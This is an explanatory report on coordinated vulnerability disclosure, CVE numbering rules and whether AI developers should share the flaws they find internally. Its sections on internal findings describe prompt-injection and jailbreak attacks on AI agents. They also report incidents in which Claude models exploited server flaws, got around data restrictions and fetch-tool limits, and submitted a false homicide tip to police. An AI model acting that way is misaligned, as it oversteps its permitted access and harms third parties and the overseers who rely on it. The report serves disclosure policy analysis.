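# Should frontier AI developers share the security flaws they find with public vulnerability programmes?

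## How software flaws are reported, numbered and fixed

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting security flaws in software to those who can repair them, and later to the public. A vulnerability is a weakness in software that lets someone read what should be secret (a breach of confidentiality), change what should stay as it is (integrity) or stop a system from working (availability). Academics, hobbyists, security firms and vendors' own staff have long found most of these flaws. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have recently begun finding them too, because their models can search code for flaws. The customs and institutions of disclosure are much older than those models, and an invented case is the easiest way to see how they fit together.

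### One bug, from discovery to installation

Suppose two volunteers are the maintainers of a small open-source library that decodes image files, meaning they are responsible for looking after it. Anyone may read and reuse the code, and a phone maker, a browser developer and a supplier of hospital software all use it in their products. A security researcher notices that the library miscalculates the size of certain very wide images, sets aside too little memory, and then writes image data past the end of that memory. To confirm that the flaw is a vulnerability, she builds an image that makes a test program run a command she chose. Her image is an exploit, an input or program that turns a vulnerability into a working attack. Until a fix exists, the flaw is also called a zero-day, because the maintainers have had zero days to repair it.

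The finder of a flaw usually follows coordinated disclosure, telling the responsible vendor or maintainer first, and the public after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* summarises the process as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else should have it, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". A researcher who finds a flaw in software maintained by volunteers would write to them privately, with steps to reproduce the problem and perhaps a proposed patch.

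This can already go wrong. The library may list no security contact, or the volunteers may have stopped working on the project. They may also overlook her report among bad ones. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, speakers described maintainers sorting through duplicates, false positives and AI-written reports so long that genuine findings were hard to assess. Or the volunteers may reply that the bug is harmless and that they will not fix it. In such cases, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, treats the report as an ordinary bug that people can discuss openly, and publishes the details (Google Project Zero, 2019).

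If the volunteers accept the report, an embargo begins, during which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret while the maintainers prepare a fix. The phone maker would like to be told during the embargo, so that its own update is ready on the day the flaw is made public. Project Zero refuses such requests by default, having seen early sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about who is included. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates difficult cases, shares more widely. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows early notice to anyone trusted who can help with the solution, and to critical infrastructure sites that CERT/CC believes to be at risk. Early notice gives each extra recipient time to prepare but increases the risk of a leak. An embargo can also fail without a leak if a second party finds the same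 flaw independently, which is known as rediscovery. The researcher and the volunteers may never learn that this has happened.

On day 40 the volunteers have a patch, a few lines that check the image's size before setting memory aside. The first attempt may not be right, as Project Zero has seen patches that were incomplete or introduced another vulnerability. Because the software is open source, the volunteers have to publish the changed code, and anyone can compare it with the old version to work out what was wrong. Project Zero therefore regards a public source patch as usually equivalent to disclosure, even when the maintainers do not label it as a security change.

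The flaw gets a public name along with the patch. A CVE record is an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list that gives one vulnerability a unique number. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation allowed to assign those numbers within an agreed scope. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first chance to assign a number to the CNA with the most appropriate scope, which is often the product's supplier. Two volunteers are unlikely to be a CNA, so MITRE might assign the number instead. MITRE is the non-profit that runs the list and acts as a "CNA of last resort", typically where the supplier has no CNA of its own.

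A number can be reserved before it is made public, and OpenAI often reserves one early in its handling of a report and keeps it private until disclosure. Once a CNA has made a number public, it should publish the full record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The phone, the browser and the hospital system share the same faulty code, so the rules allow only one number for all three, which prevents three vendors from announcing what looks like three separate flaws.

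Users are not protected until the fix is installed, and attackers can study the published patch in the meantime. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes two delays. The "patch gap" usually means the time between the release of a fix and its installation by the user. An "upstream patch gap" comes before it, when the volunteers have published their fix but the phone maker has not yet built it into the phone's software. The hospital may be even worse off, because its supplier may not know that its product contains the library. Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat told the July forum that inconsistent naming and incomplete identifiers make it hard to trace a flaw in a component to the products that contain it.

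### Who names, ranks and mediates

Each record in the CVE list gives a software flaw one identifier that everybody can use. *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the list's sole sponsor, and that in April 2026 the list held 327,000 records from a programme with 502 CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), the organisations that assign the identifiers. Ray Carney of the security firm Tenable pointed out that a hospital's administrator cannot tell from a record whether to deal with that flaw before the forty others awaiting attention.

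The CVE Program imposes no disclosure policy on its members, who set their own embargoes and deadlines. Its rules bar a member from numbering a flaw it does not intend to disclose, unless the flaw is already public or someone is expected to publish it. The CVE list is therefore a catalogue of public flaws, and a company cannot use it to store secret ones indefinitely.

Ranking begins with the National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST "enriches" CVE records with severity scores and lists of affected products. It used to aim to do this for every record, but submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, yet the backlog kept growing. Since 15 April 2026 it has prioritised certain groups of records, including those for flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities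 (The Hacker News, 2026). The others stay in the database as "lowest priority", and users can email NIST to request enrichment. A flaw in an obscure image library could easily fall into this group, and the hospital would then have a number for the flaw but quite possibly no NIST list of the products that contain it.

CISA's catalogue is much narrower than either of these, because it includes only flaws that somebody has exploited. It has legal force only for US federal civilian agencies, though CISA encourages all organisations to prioritise the flaws in it. A CISA directive of June 2026, BOD 26-04, sorts flaws by four criteria. If a flaw meets all four, CyberScoop reported, an agency must fix it within three days and check whether intruders have already used it. In *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on Tuesday 27 October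 that agencies had two days left to comply with an order on flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

The researcher would turn to CERT/CC if the volunteers never answered, or if a dozen vendors had copied the faulty code and someone had to coordinate their response. CERT/CC's staff first try to verify the report and decide whether to take the case. If they accept, they contact the vendors. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, they plan to publish 45 days after the first attempt at contact, or on another date that they negotiate.

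Coordinators also turn down sound reports because they don't have time to handle them all. According to CERT/CC, common reasons are a low severity score, a very small user base and a lack of strong evidence. If CERT/CC declines a report, the finder can try the vendor again or publish alone, preferably without a full working exploit. The finder may also publish at any other time, because CERT/CC regards the reporter as the owner of the information.

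### Why ninety days

For more than a decade Google's researchers let vendors decide when a flaw became public. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. A deadline puts pressure on the vendor, because the flaw will become public on a fixed date whether or not a patch exists, and customers will ask why there isn't one. CERT/CC (2000) adopted a 45-day limit in October of that year, before Google's Project Zero existed. Project Zero chose 90 days, which others came to regard as fair. Tom's Hardware's *Google Project Zero Tests New Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, from 2020, noted that there was no hard rule but that most researchers either coordinated publication with the vendor or gave it at least 90 days.

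From 2021, Google Project Zero gave users time to install a patch before it published the details of a flaw. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a vendor shipped a fix within 90 days, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix. If Project Zero had found the image bug, which was fixed on day 40, it would have published the details on day 70. When attackers were already using a flaw, the vendor had seven days to fix it instead of 90.

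The pressure of Project Zero's 90-day deadline seems to have worked, though I would not take the figures as the effect of deadlines in general. By the end of July 2025, Project Zero had applied the deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities and published only 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had fixed about 95.5% in time. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years.

Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for bugs that other people reported.

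One objection to publishing unfixed flaws is that it helps attackers. Project Zero replied that few flaws were published unfixed, that turning one of its reports into a reliable attack took skill and effort, and that attackers capable of it could usually find another way in. CERT/CC argues that flaws would not stay secret anyway, because finders often feel they have no choice but to go public when vendors ignore them.

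A 90-day deadline makes sense if fixing a flaw takes weeks and few others will find it in the meantime. Fixing takes that long because somebody has to diagnose the flaw, write a patch, test it and fit it into a release. CERT/CC considers even 45 days "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization". There would be no hurry if nobody else were going to find the flaw, but Project Zero set its deadline partly on evidence that attackers regularly found the same bugs. If many people were about to find it, however, three months of silence would mainly keep users from learning that they were at risk.

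In November 2026 two large finders concluded that these assumptions had failed. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would drop the extra 30 days, because attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. The team will publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, falling to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028, in most cases whether or not a fix exists. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days later, cuts the AI company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic argues that models can help write fixes and that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to call in an outside coordinator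 after 15 days instead of 30.

Under Project Zero's 2028 rule, the image bug would become public ten days before the volunteers finished their patch. Vendors warned Project Zero of this danger. They also warned that vendors would fix bugs with short deadlines before more serious ones, and that some would stop trying if they thought they couldn't meet the deadline. For these reasons, Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages. Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

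In 2026, AI models began to find so many flaws that a few AI companies became major finders of bugs in other people's software. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a powerful model for defensive work, helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026), but Anthropic (2026) judges that cyber risk has not fallen enough. The US government has launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, though experts told Geller that its promises were overblown (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* offers AI companies a trial role in assigning numbers. The older customs developed around individual researchers with a single flaw to report,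 who were expected to tell the maintainers privately but had no particular duty to the shared programmes. It is an open question whether a company with thousands of unpublished findings owes those programmes more.

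## Which internal findings could be shared

Internal findings are security flaws that a company's own staff, tools or models discover, as opposed to flaws that outsiders report. An AI company's security team might know of a memory error in someone else's image library, a bug that lets one customer of its own cloud service see another's files, and a wording that gets its chatbot to help with something it normally refuses. No single programme suits all three. The library's users need a patch and a way to learn that it exists. The cloud customers have nothing to install because the company repairs its own servers, and an ordinary patch cannot fix the chatbot.

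### Four kinds of finding

Most findings can be classified by whose system has the flaw and whether the flaw is in software or in a model's behaviour. A security flaw in software is a conventional vulnerability, the kind that CVE records describe. A model flaw is a weakness in how a model behaves, such as giving help that its developer trained it to refuse, and it may involve no faulty code. Security researchers call a prompt that gets round a model's refusals a jailbreak.

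| Finding | Who can fix it | Must users act? | Which public programme accepts it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability in the developer's own product | The developer | Yes, if they installed the software and it doesn't update itself; no, if the developer hosts it | The CVE list, though some companies rarely number flaws in hosted services |
| Vulnerability in someone else's product | The vendor or maintainer, then every vendor that reuses the code | Usually | The CVE list, with CERT/CC or Gold Eagle as possible go-betweens |
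| Model flaw in the developer's own model | The developer, often only in part | No, unless they run their own copy of the model | Rarely the CVE list; some registries of AI flaws |
| Model flaw in another company's model | The other company, often only in part | No, unless they run their own copy | Rarely the CVE list; the same registries, beside the other company's own reporting form |

The registries in the last two rows are newer and less uniform than the CVE list. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents involving any company's system, while AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, accepts only vulnerabilities and hazards. MITRE's ATLAS form accepts only incidents. Eight of the 12 systems pass reports on to other organisations or coordinate with them.

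The line between a vulnerability and a model flaw is less firm than the table suggests. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Longpre and colleagues define a "flaw" in almost the same words, but also include violations of safety policies. A jailbreak plainly violates a safety policy, but whether it also violates a security policy depends on how broadly one defines security, and each CNA, or numbering authority, has to judge that for itself.

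One CVE rule points towards excluding jailbreaks. Under it, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific bug. The rule covers detection and exploit mitigation in general, but it seems to fit a filter that catches most harmful requests and misses some. Another rule favours inclusion, because a CNA that cannot decide whether a flaw qualifies after a good-faith effort should lean towards assigning a number.

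### Five examples

Suppose a company finds that its coding tool, which programmers install on their own laptops, will run a command hidden in a project's settings file. This is an ordinary vulnerability in the company's own product, and everyone with an old copy has to update. Under the CVE rules, a CNA should disclose and number a flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires action by anyone else. The rules make no exception for flaws that suppliers find themselves. But "should" marks a recommendation, so a company that fixes the flaw in a routine update without mentioning it would not break a binding rule.

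It is less clear whether a bug on the company's own servers belongs in a public programme. Suppose the company fixes it in an afternoon, which protects every user at once, and the logs suggest that nobody exploited it. A CVE record would give users no patch to look for. But a CNA may not refuse a CVE number solely because the flaw is in a cloud service or an AI product, and the CVE format has a tag, "exclusively-hosted-service", for such records. The rules also recommend a record where other parties need to assess their own risk. A customer whose confidential files were on that server might want to do so, since logs can be incomplete. The CVE Board, which governs the programme, has treated the question as open. Its minutes from before a 2025 conference include a proposal for a panel on cloud vulnerabilities and "no-action CVEs", which are presumably records of flaws that require no action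 from users.

The third case is prompt injection against an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as a browser or a command line. Someone hides instructions in a web page, and the agent reads the page and follows them as if its user had written them. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes an attack on Anthropic's coding agent that began with a request to summarise a web page. The agent was in its default mode, which let it choose and run tools without asking, and each step it took was defensible on its own.

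Prompt injection is partly a model flaw and partly a software flaw. The model tends to follow whatever it reads, and no developer can remove that tendency with a few lines of code. But the agent is also ordinary software, and its makers decide which commands it may run without permission. They can change that in an update, which users then have to install. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a CVE working group took a similar view in a draft guide for companies that release AI products, writing that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

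The choice affects how many CVE numbers a prompt injection would get if it worked on ten products built on the same model. If there is a secure way to use another product's functions, the CVE rules require a separate number for each product that uses them insecurely. If there isn't, all the products share one number. The CNAs would therefore have to decide whether anyone can build a safe agent on that model, which is still a research question. When in doubt, they should assign separate numbers.

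Real attacks often combine the two kinds of flaw. TechRadar reported on "Cloudy Day", a chain of three weaknesses that the security firm Oasis found in Claude. The attack started with hidden instructions in a link. It also used a route for sending data out and an open redirect, a common web bug that lets a trusted address forward visitors elsewhere. At the time of the report, Anthropic had patched one weakness and was working on the others. A company that found such a chain itself could report the web bug as a vulnerability and handle the model's obedience to hidden instructions separately, but neither report alone would explain the danger.

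The fourth case is a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. A company that discovers one while testing its own model has also found a flaw in its competitors' models, but it can repair only its own. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports of AI flaws don't share them with others by default, so the finder has to notify each affected developer. The reporting forms also differ, with seven fields in OpenAI's form on the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd and 53 in MITRE ATLAS's. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, is meant to let a finder fill in one form and send it to several developers and registries.

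The CVE list would be an awkward substitute even if it accepted jailbreaks. Products share a CVE number when they share the vulnerable code, but companies train their models separately, so each model would probably get its own number. Readers would then have to work out from the descriptions that the same jailbreak worked on all of them.

A bug in a widely used open-source library is easy to share, and existing disclosure practices fit it best. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers such findings, and by 2 November 2026 Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 of them across 680 open-source projects. OpenAI has a separate policy for flaws in other people's software.

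Sometimes a company finds a bug in a library while examining its own product. If the company is a CNA, it has to notify the library's maintainers and, if they are also a CNA, give them the first chance to assign a CVE number. When the company updates the library in its product, it must not treat that update as a new vulnerability. The public record therefore lists the bug as a flaw in the library, which is useful for anyone else who runs it.

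### Flaws and incidents

A flaw is a condition that can last for years without doing any harm, whereas Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in "harm, loss, or policy violations". Companies have reason to report the two differently. People affected by an incident want to know about it quickly, but publishing the details of an unfixed flaw may cause more incidents.

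Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents that involved more than one kind of flaw. In one group of cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. This unauthorised use resulted from both a conventional vulnerability, which only the server's operator could fix, and Claude's readiness to exploit it, which only Anthropic could change. Anthropic published an account of the incidents but did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

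Another of its cases involved no software vulnerability that a public programme could record. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came across a police tip form for an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and submitted an invented tip. The form worked as intended, and the weakness was in Claude's instructions and judgement. The instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police marked the tip as spam and never investigated it, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

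The two remaining groups in Anthropic's report are borderline cases. In one, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. In the other, it used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its own fetch tool. If the restriction on the data was badly built, the data's owner has a vulnerability to repair. The gap in the fetch tool looks like a flaw in Anthropic's own software, though it might only be an imperfect filter of the kind the CVE rules tend to exclude.

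An incident can also be public even if its cause does not belong in the CVE list. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, logged earlier breaches during Anthropic's tests as an incident. Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations between April and July 2026 because somebody had misconfigured the test environments, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Other companies may want to know about that mistake so they can check their own tests. But a private test environment is not a product that anyone else uses, and the CVE rules advise against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available.

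### What OpenAI's numbering policy leaves out

In November 2025, OpenAI published its policy on assigning CVE numbers. It covers vulnerabilities in OpenAI's products "discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes", which it elsewhere describes as issues that external parties report. The policy doesn't forbid CVE numbers for flaws that OpenAI's own staff find, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to assigning them.

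This limit is reasonable, partly because internal teams find many flaws in code that has not yet reached users, and a CVE record for such a flaw would help nobody. The policy also sets out what outside researchers can expect, including a reply within three business days and public credit if they want it, and employees don't need those assurances. Publishing every minor finding could also create too many public records if a company's models search its code every day.

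These reasons are much weaker once the flawed software is on people's computers. A user with an old version of a coding tool runs the same risk whether an employee or an outsider found the bug, and an attacker can compare the old version with the new one in either case. Who finds a flaw may also be a matter of luck. Ken Williams of Broadcom told the CVE Program's forum in July 2026 that organisations sometimes find a flaw internally and then receive a report of it from an outsider months later. Under a policy like OpenAI's, a flaw could therefore qualify for a CVE number because the company was slow to fix it.

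OpenAI "will generally not reserve" a CVE number for a server-side issue either. Its policy gives no reason, but the best one is probably that CVE records help people find and update vulnerable software, and customers cannot update OpenAI's servers. Thousands of records that require no action would make it harder for a hospital's administrator to spot the few that do. But without these records, customers and researchers lose a standard record of how often and for how long the service has been at risk, and other companies that run similar systems lose a chance to look for the same mistake.

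The CVE rules give outsiders a way around such a refusal. If the responsible CNA declines to number a public flaw or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, another CNA must assign the number. If the flaw is not yet public, and the responsible CNA accepts that it exists but chooses not to number it, the requester can ask a CNA of last resort. An outsider who found a serious flaw in ChatGPT's servers might therefore obtain a CVE record even if OpenAI declined to assign a number. Outsiders can't do this for a flaw that OpenAI found and repaired in private, because they don't know about it.

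OpenAI also excludes model safety issues, including jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and asks people to report them through other channels. A CVE record has to name at least one affected product, and it should name the versions that contain the fix. That is hard to do for a jailbreak, because the same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and retraining may block the original wording but not a paraphrase. An administrator reading the record would also have nothing to install. But without a shared identifier, two companies cannot easily tell whether they know of the same jailbreak.

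The list of excluded issues does not include prompt injection. An injection that made an agent send out a user's files would compromise confidentiality. The policy would therefore appear to cover an outsider's report of one, at least when the flaw is in software that OpenAI distributes.

The remaining exclusions are narrower. OpenAI assigns numbers only to flaws that are exploitable and important, and it gives none to informational findings, misconfigurations or "defense-in-depth" fixes. A defence-in-depth fix adds a second barrier where the first still holds. Numbering it would make a company that strengthens its products look worse than one that leaves them alone. A misconfiguration often affects a single installation, so a public record would be of little use to others. However, the CVE rules recommend that CNAs count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, because everyone who installs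 the product gets the same settings. OpenAI's policy doesn't distinguish between misconfigurations and insecure defaults, so it is unclear whether a dangerous default in its coding tool would get a number.

Under this policy, OpenAI's CVE records therefore mostly cover important, exploitable flaws that outsiders found in software the company distributes. Someone who counted these records to judge how secure OpenAI's products are would learn very little about the flaws its own staff had found, or about its servers and models.

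### Where other companies draw the line

Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. According to Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, it may assign numbers to flaws in software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Because this scope covers services, it includes hosted products. But the scope only defines which flaws Anthropic may number, and the CVE rules give a CNA considerable discretion within its scope. Anthropic's policy for flaws that Claude discovers covers open-source software and closed-source software that Anthropic has permission to test. A separate policy covers outsiders' reports about Anthropic's own products. Neither policy clearly covers a flaw that Anthropic's staff find in its own hosted chatbot.

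Google's approach to model flaws is clearest in its bug bounty. The bounty pays outsiders for reports but doesn't determine which flaws get a CVE number. Google distinguishes four types of prompt attack, as Longpre and colleagues describe, and accepts reports of three in this programme. Reports that a model produced forbidden content go elsewhere.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) made the most systematic comparison of such policies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. They took 264 companies from nine lists of AI products kept by the market-research firm Gartner and looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug-bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI security issues. Among companies that provide models, 48% mentioned such issues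 and only 8% had no reporting channel.

Piao and colleagues then recorded which types of AI flaw each policy accepted or excluded. Some of the results were:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Share that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (planting harmful training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
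| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are based on very few policies, and the figure in the last row would double if one company changed its policy on hallucinations. The overall order is more believable because it matches the reasons companies gave. They readily accept flaws that threaten data or their own intellectual property. They said they exclude other types because the behaviour is expected, has no demonstrable security impact or can't be reproduced consistently. Google wrote that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session" and that preventing every jailbreak may be infeasible.

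The study measures which reports companies are willing to accept from outsiders. It contains no data on what their own staff find or where those findings go, and a company that refuses to pay outsiders for jailbreaks may still collect and fix many of them itself. The numbering of vulnerabilities also doesn't match the distinctions companies make when deciding which reports to accept. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) analysed AI-related entries in the CVE list from 2021 to 2025 and used a separate category for "adversarial AI", but considered it unclear whether the programme is ready to capture such flaws adequately.

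Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving the companies that mentioned AI. Most of the incidents concerned content safety, whereas the policies concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. If the same pattern holds for internal findings, the flaws with the clearest route into a public programme differ from those behind most of the recorded incidents.

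## The public programmes and the private schemes beside them

A company that finds a flaw in someone else's software can report it directly to the maintainer. The public programmes do narrower jobs and don't replace direct reporting. The CVE list gives a flaw a public name. Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse, receives reports of flaws that aren't yet public through the VINCE website, sorts them and passes some to people who can coordinate a fix. CISA's catalogue lists flaws that attackers are already using. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supervises some of the organisations that assign CVE numbers and runs a platform for urgent reports from manufacturers.

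| Where a company can send a finding | What it accepts | Who learns of it before the public | What happens next | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE list, for the company's own products | Flaws the company means to disclose | Nobody outside the company has to | The company, if it is a CNA, assigns a number and publishes a record | Control of the number, wording and date |
| CVE list, under the pilot for AI companies | Flaws in products whose suppliers have no CNA | The supplier | The company may publish a record after 72 hours | A number without waiting for another organisation |
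| Gold Eagle, through VINCE | Software vulnerabilities, from anyone | CERT/CC, the vendors it contacts and perhaps other agencies | Software sorts the reports, and CERT/CC chooses which to coordinate | Possible help in reaching vendors |
| CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws | Flaws that attackers are already using | CISA | If CISA lists the flaw, federal agencies have to fix it by a deadline | Faster patching by those agencies |
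| ENISA's reporting platform | Actively exploited flaws in products sold in the EU | European authorities | The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours | Compliance with EU law |

The last two rows matter least for internal findings, because a flaw that a company's own model has just found usually has no known attackers and so qualifies for neither CISA's catalogue nor the European platform. CISA did open its catalogue to public nominations in June 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io.

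### The CVE pilot for AI companies

The CVE list is growing much faster than forecast. In February 2026 FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, forecast 50,000 new records for the year. By April Jerry Gamblin, then at Cisco, expected about 70,000, compared with 48,171 in 2025, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that the programme had passed 67,000 by mid-September and that the forecast had risen to 96,000. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity records in June as in the busiest month before April, when Anthropic announced its bug-finding model Claude Mythos Preview.

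More than 530 CNAs assign numbers, but some assign far more than others. GitHub, the code-hosting company, had published more than 7,000 in 2026 when its employee Madison Ficorilli spoke at a conference. She believed this was an annual record for a CNA (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

An AI company that finds flaws in other people's software normally has to ask one of these CNAs for each number. The CVE Program has designed a pilot under which a frontier AI company could become a "researcher CNA" and assign the numbers itself. The ordinary CNA rules still apply, and the pilot adds stricter ones. Applicants must show that their own products are used widely enough, or matter to enough people, to justify the programme's attention.

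If an AI company in the pilot, instead of a lone researcher, had found the bug in the volunteers' image library, a person at the company would have had to validate the finding. The company would also have had to provide reproducible evidence, classify the type of weakness, identify the library by its repository or download page, and give the most usable information it could about the affected versions.

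Next, the company would check whether somebody else should assign the number. It could not number the flaw if the library's supplier were a CNA, or if the programme's list of partners named the supplier under another CNA, such as the German coordinator CERT-VDE. If the library's security policy named a CNA, the company would have to work with that CNA unless its terms made this impossible.

Two volunteers probably fit none of these cases, so the company would tell them about the flaw and explain that they could get a number from any CNA. If no other CNA had published a record after 72 hours, the company could assign a number and publish the record itself.

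Three days is very short for people who maintain a library in their spare time, and attackers can use a public record to find the flaw. The pilot also requires companies to notify maintainers before disclosing a flaw and to "minimize avoidable zero-day exposure". A company with an unpatched flaw should presumably wait longer than 72 hours, but the pilot sets no minimum embargo. The time volunteers get therefore depends on the company's policy. From January 2027, Anthropic's policy will allow 30 or 45 days.

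Where feasible, the company must also propose a fix or another way to reduce the danger, unless the maintainers have said they don't want one. It must answer reasonable questions about alternatives, such as whether the library could reject a much broader class of bad images. It is uncertain how much work this would save the volunteers. At the CVE Program's July forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed had needed no human changes. But a bank's engineers know their own code and release process, while an AI company would be proposing changes to a project it may never have used. Ken Williams of Broadcom warned that AI can find a real flaw and still recommend a weak repair.

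Another rule limits the number of records. The company must assess whether the flaw is likely to matter in real installations, and must not number it if attackers could reach it only in an installation that is unsupported or has no real-world importance. The ordinary rules, by contrast, tell a CNA to lean towards assigning a number when it can't decide, so the pilot's designers seem to have worried more about flooding the list than about gaps in it. But a company can't avoid the list by announcing its discoveries on a blog, because any public disclosure that meets the programme's criteria should get a record, however minor the flaw.

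A company also cannot save effort by putting several flaws into one record. At least one CNA had started doing this, citing rising volumes as a reason, according to the CVE Board's minutes of 5 August 2026. Security tools depend on separate CVE numbers to tell flaws apart. On 2 September the Board began work on making one number per vulnerability a binding requirement, with penalties that could end in removal from the programme. A company with a thousand valid findings would therefore need a thousand records, and a person would have to validate every finding.

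The pilot's advice on where to look for flaws may be its most valuable part. It recommends critical and widely deployed software, suppliers that don't respond to reports, products whose suppliers have no CNA, and areas where a bug bounty has closed. Some of these are places few others have a reason to search.

The pilot runs for six months and ends with a formal review of its outcomes, risks, workload and value to users of CVE records. The programme can then continue, change, expand, extend or end it. CVE Board members are tracking participants' performance on GitHub, and on 19 August the board asked a small group to look at scope, duplicates and credit. Credit could become contentious if, for example, a company assigned a CVE number to a bug that an unpaid researcher had reported to the same volunteers a week earlier.

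### Which companies have joined

OpenAI has been a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) since at least November 2025 and Anthropic since July 2026. The scopes that OpenAI and Callahan describe cover only each company's own products, so neither company could use that role to assign a CVE ID to a flaw that its model found in the volunteers' library.

The pilot would fill that gap, and Anthropic and OpenAI are its obvious candidates. But neither its rules nor the board's minutes of 19 August list any participants, so Anthropic's designation in July does not prove that it may assign numbers to every flaw Claude finds.

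Organisations can also become researcher CNAs outside the pilot. AISLE (2026), a security company that uses AI to find and fix flaws, announced in August that it had obtained this role through ENISA. It may assign CVE numbers to flaws in other organisations' software if no other CNA has a more specific scope and it has met the requirements for coordinated disclosure. AISLE doesn't develop frontier models, but its designation shows that the ordinary rules already allow a company that finds flaws with AI to take on this role.

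CISA has encouraged AI companies to take part. In April Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led the agency's vulnerability response branch, said they "should be better represented" in the programme. She has since decided to leave CISA and planned to start a new job in November, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Her successor will probably inherit the pilot before its review.

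### Gold Eagle, from executive order to software

CVE records describe flaws that are public or soon will be. Gold Eagle deals with an earlier stage, when a flaw is still secret and someone must decide whether it is real, whether anyone else has reported it, and whom to tell.

President Trump ordered the creation of an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to set it up with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government systems. Participation was voluntary for AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, and section 3(c) ruled out mandatory licensing.

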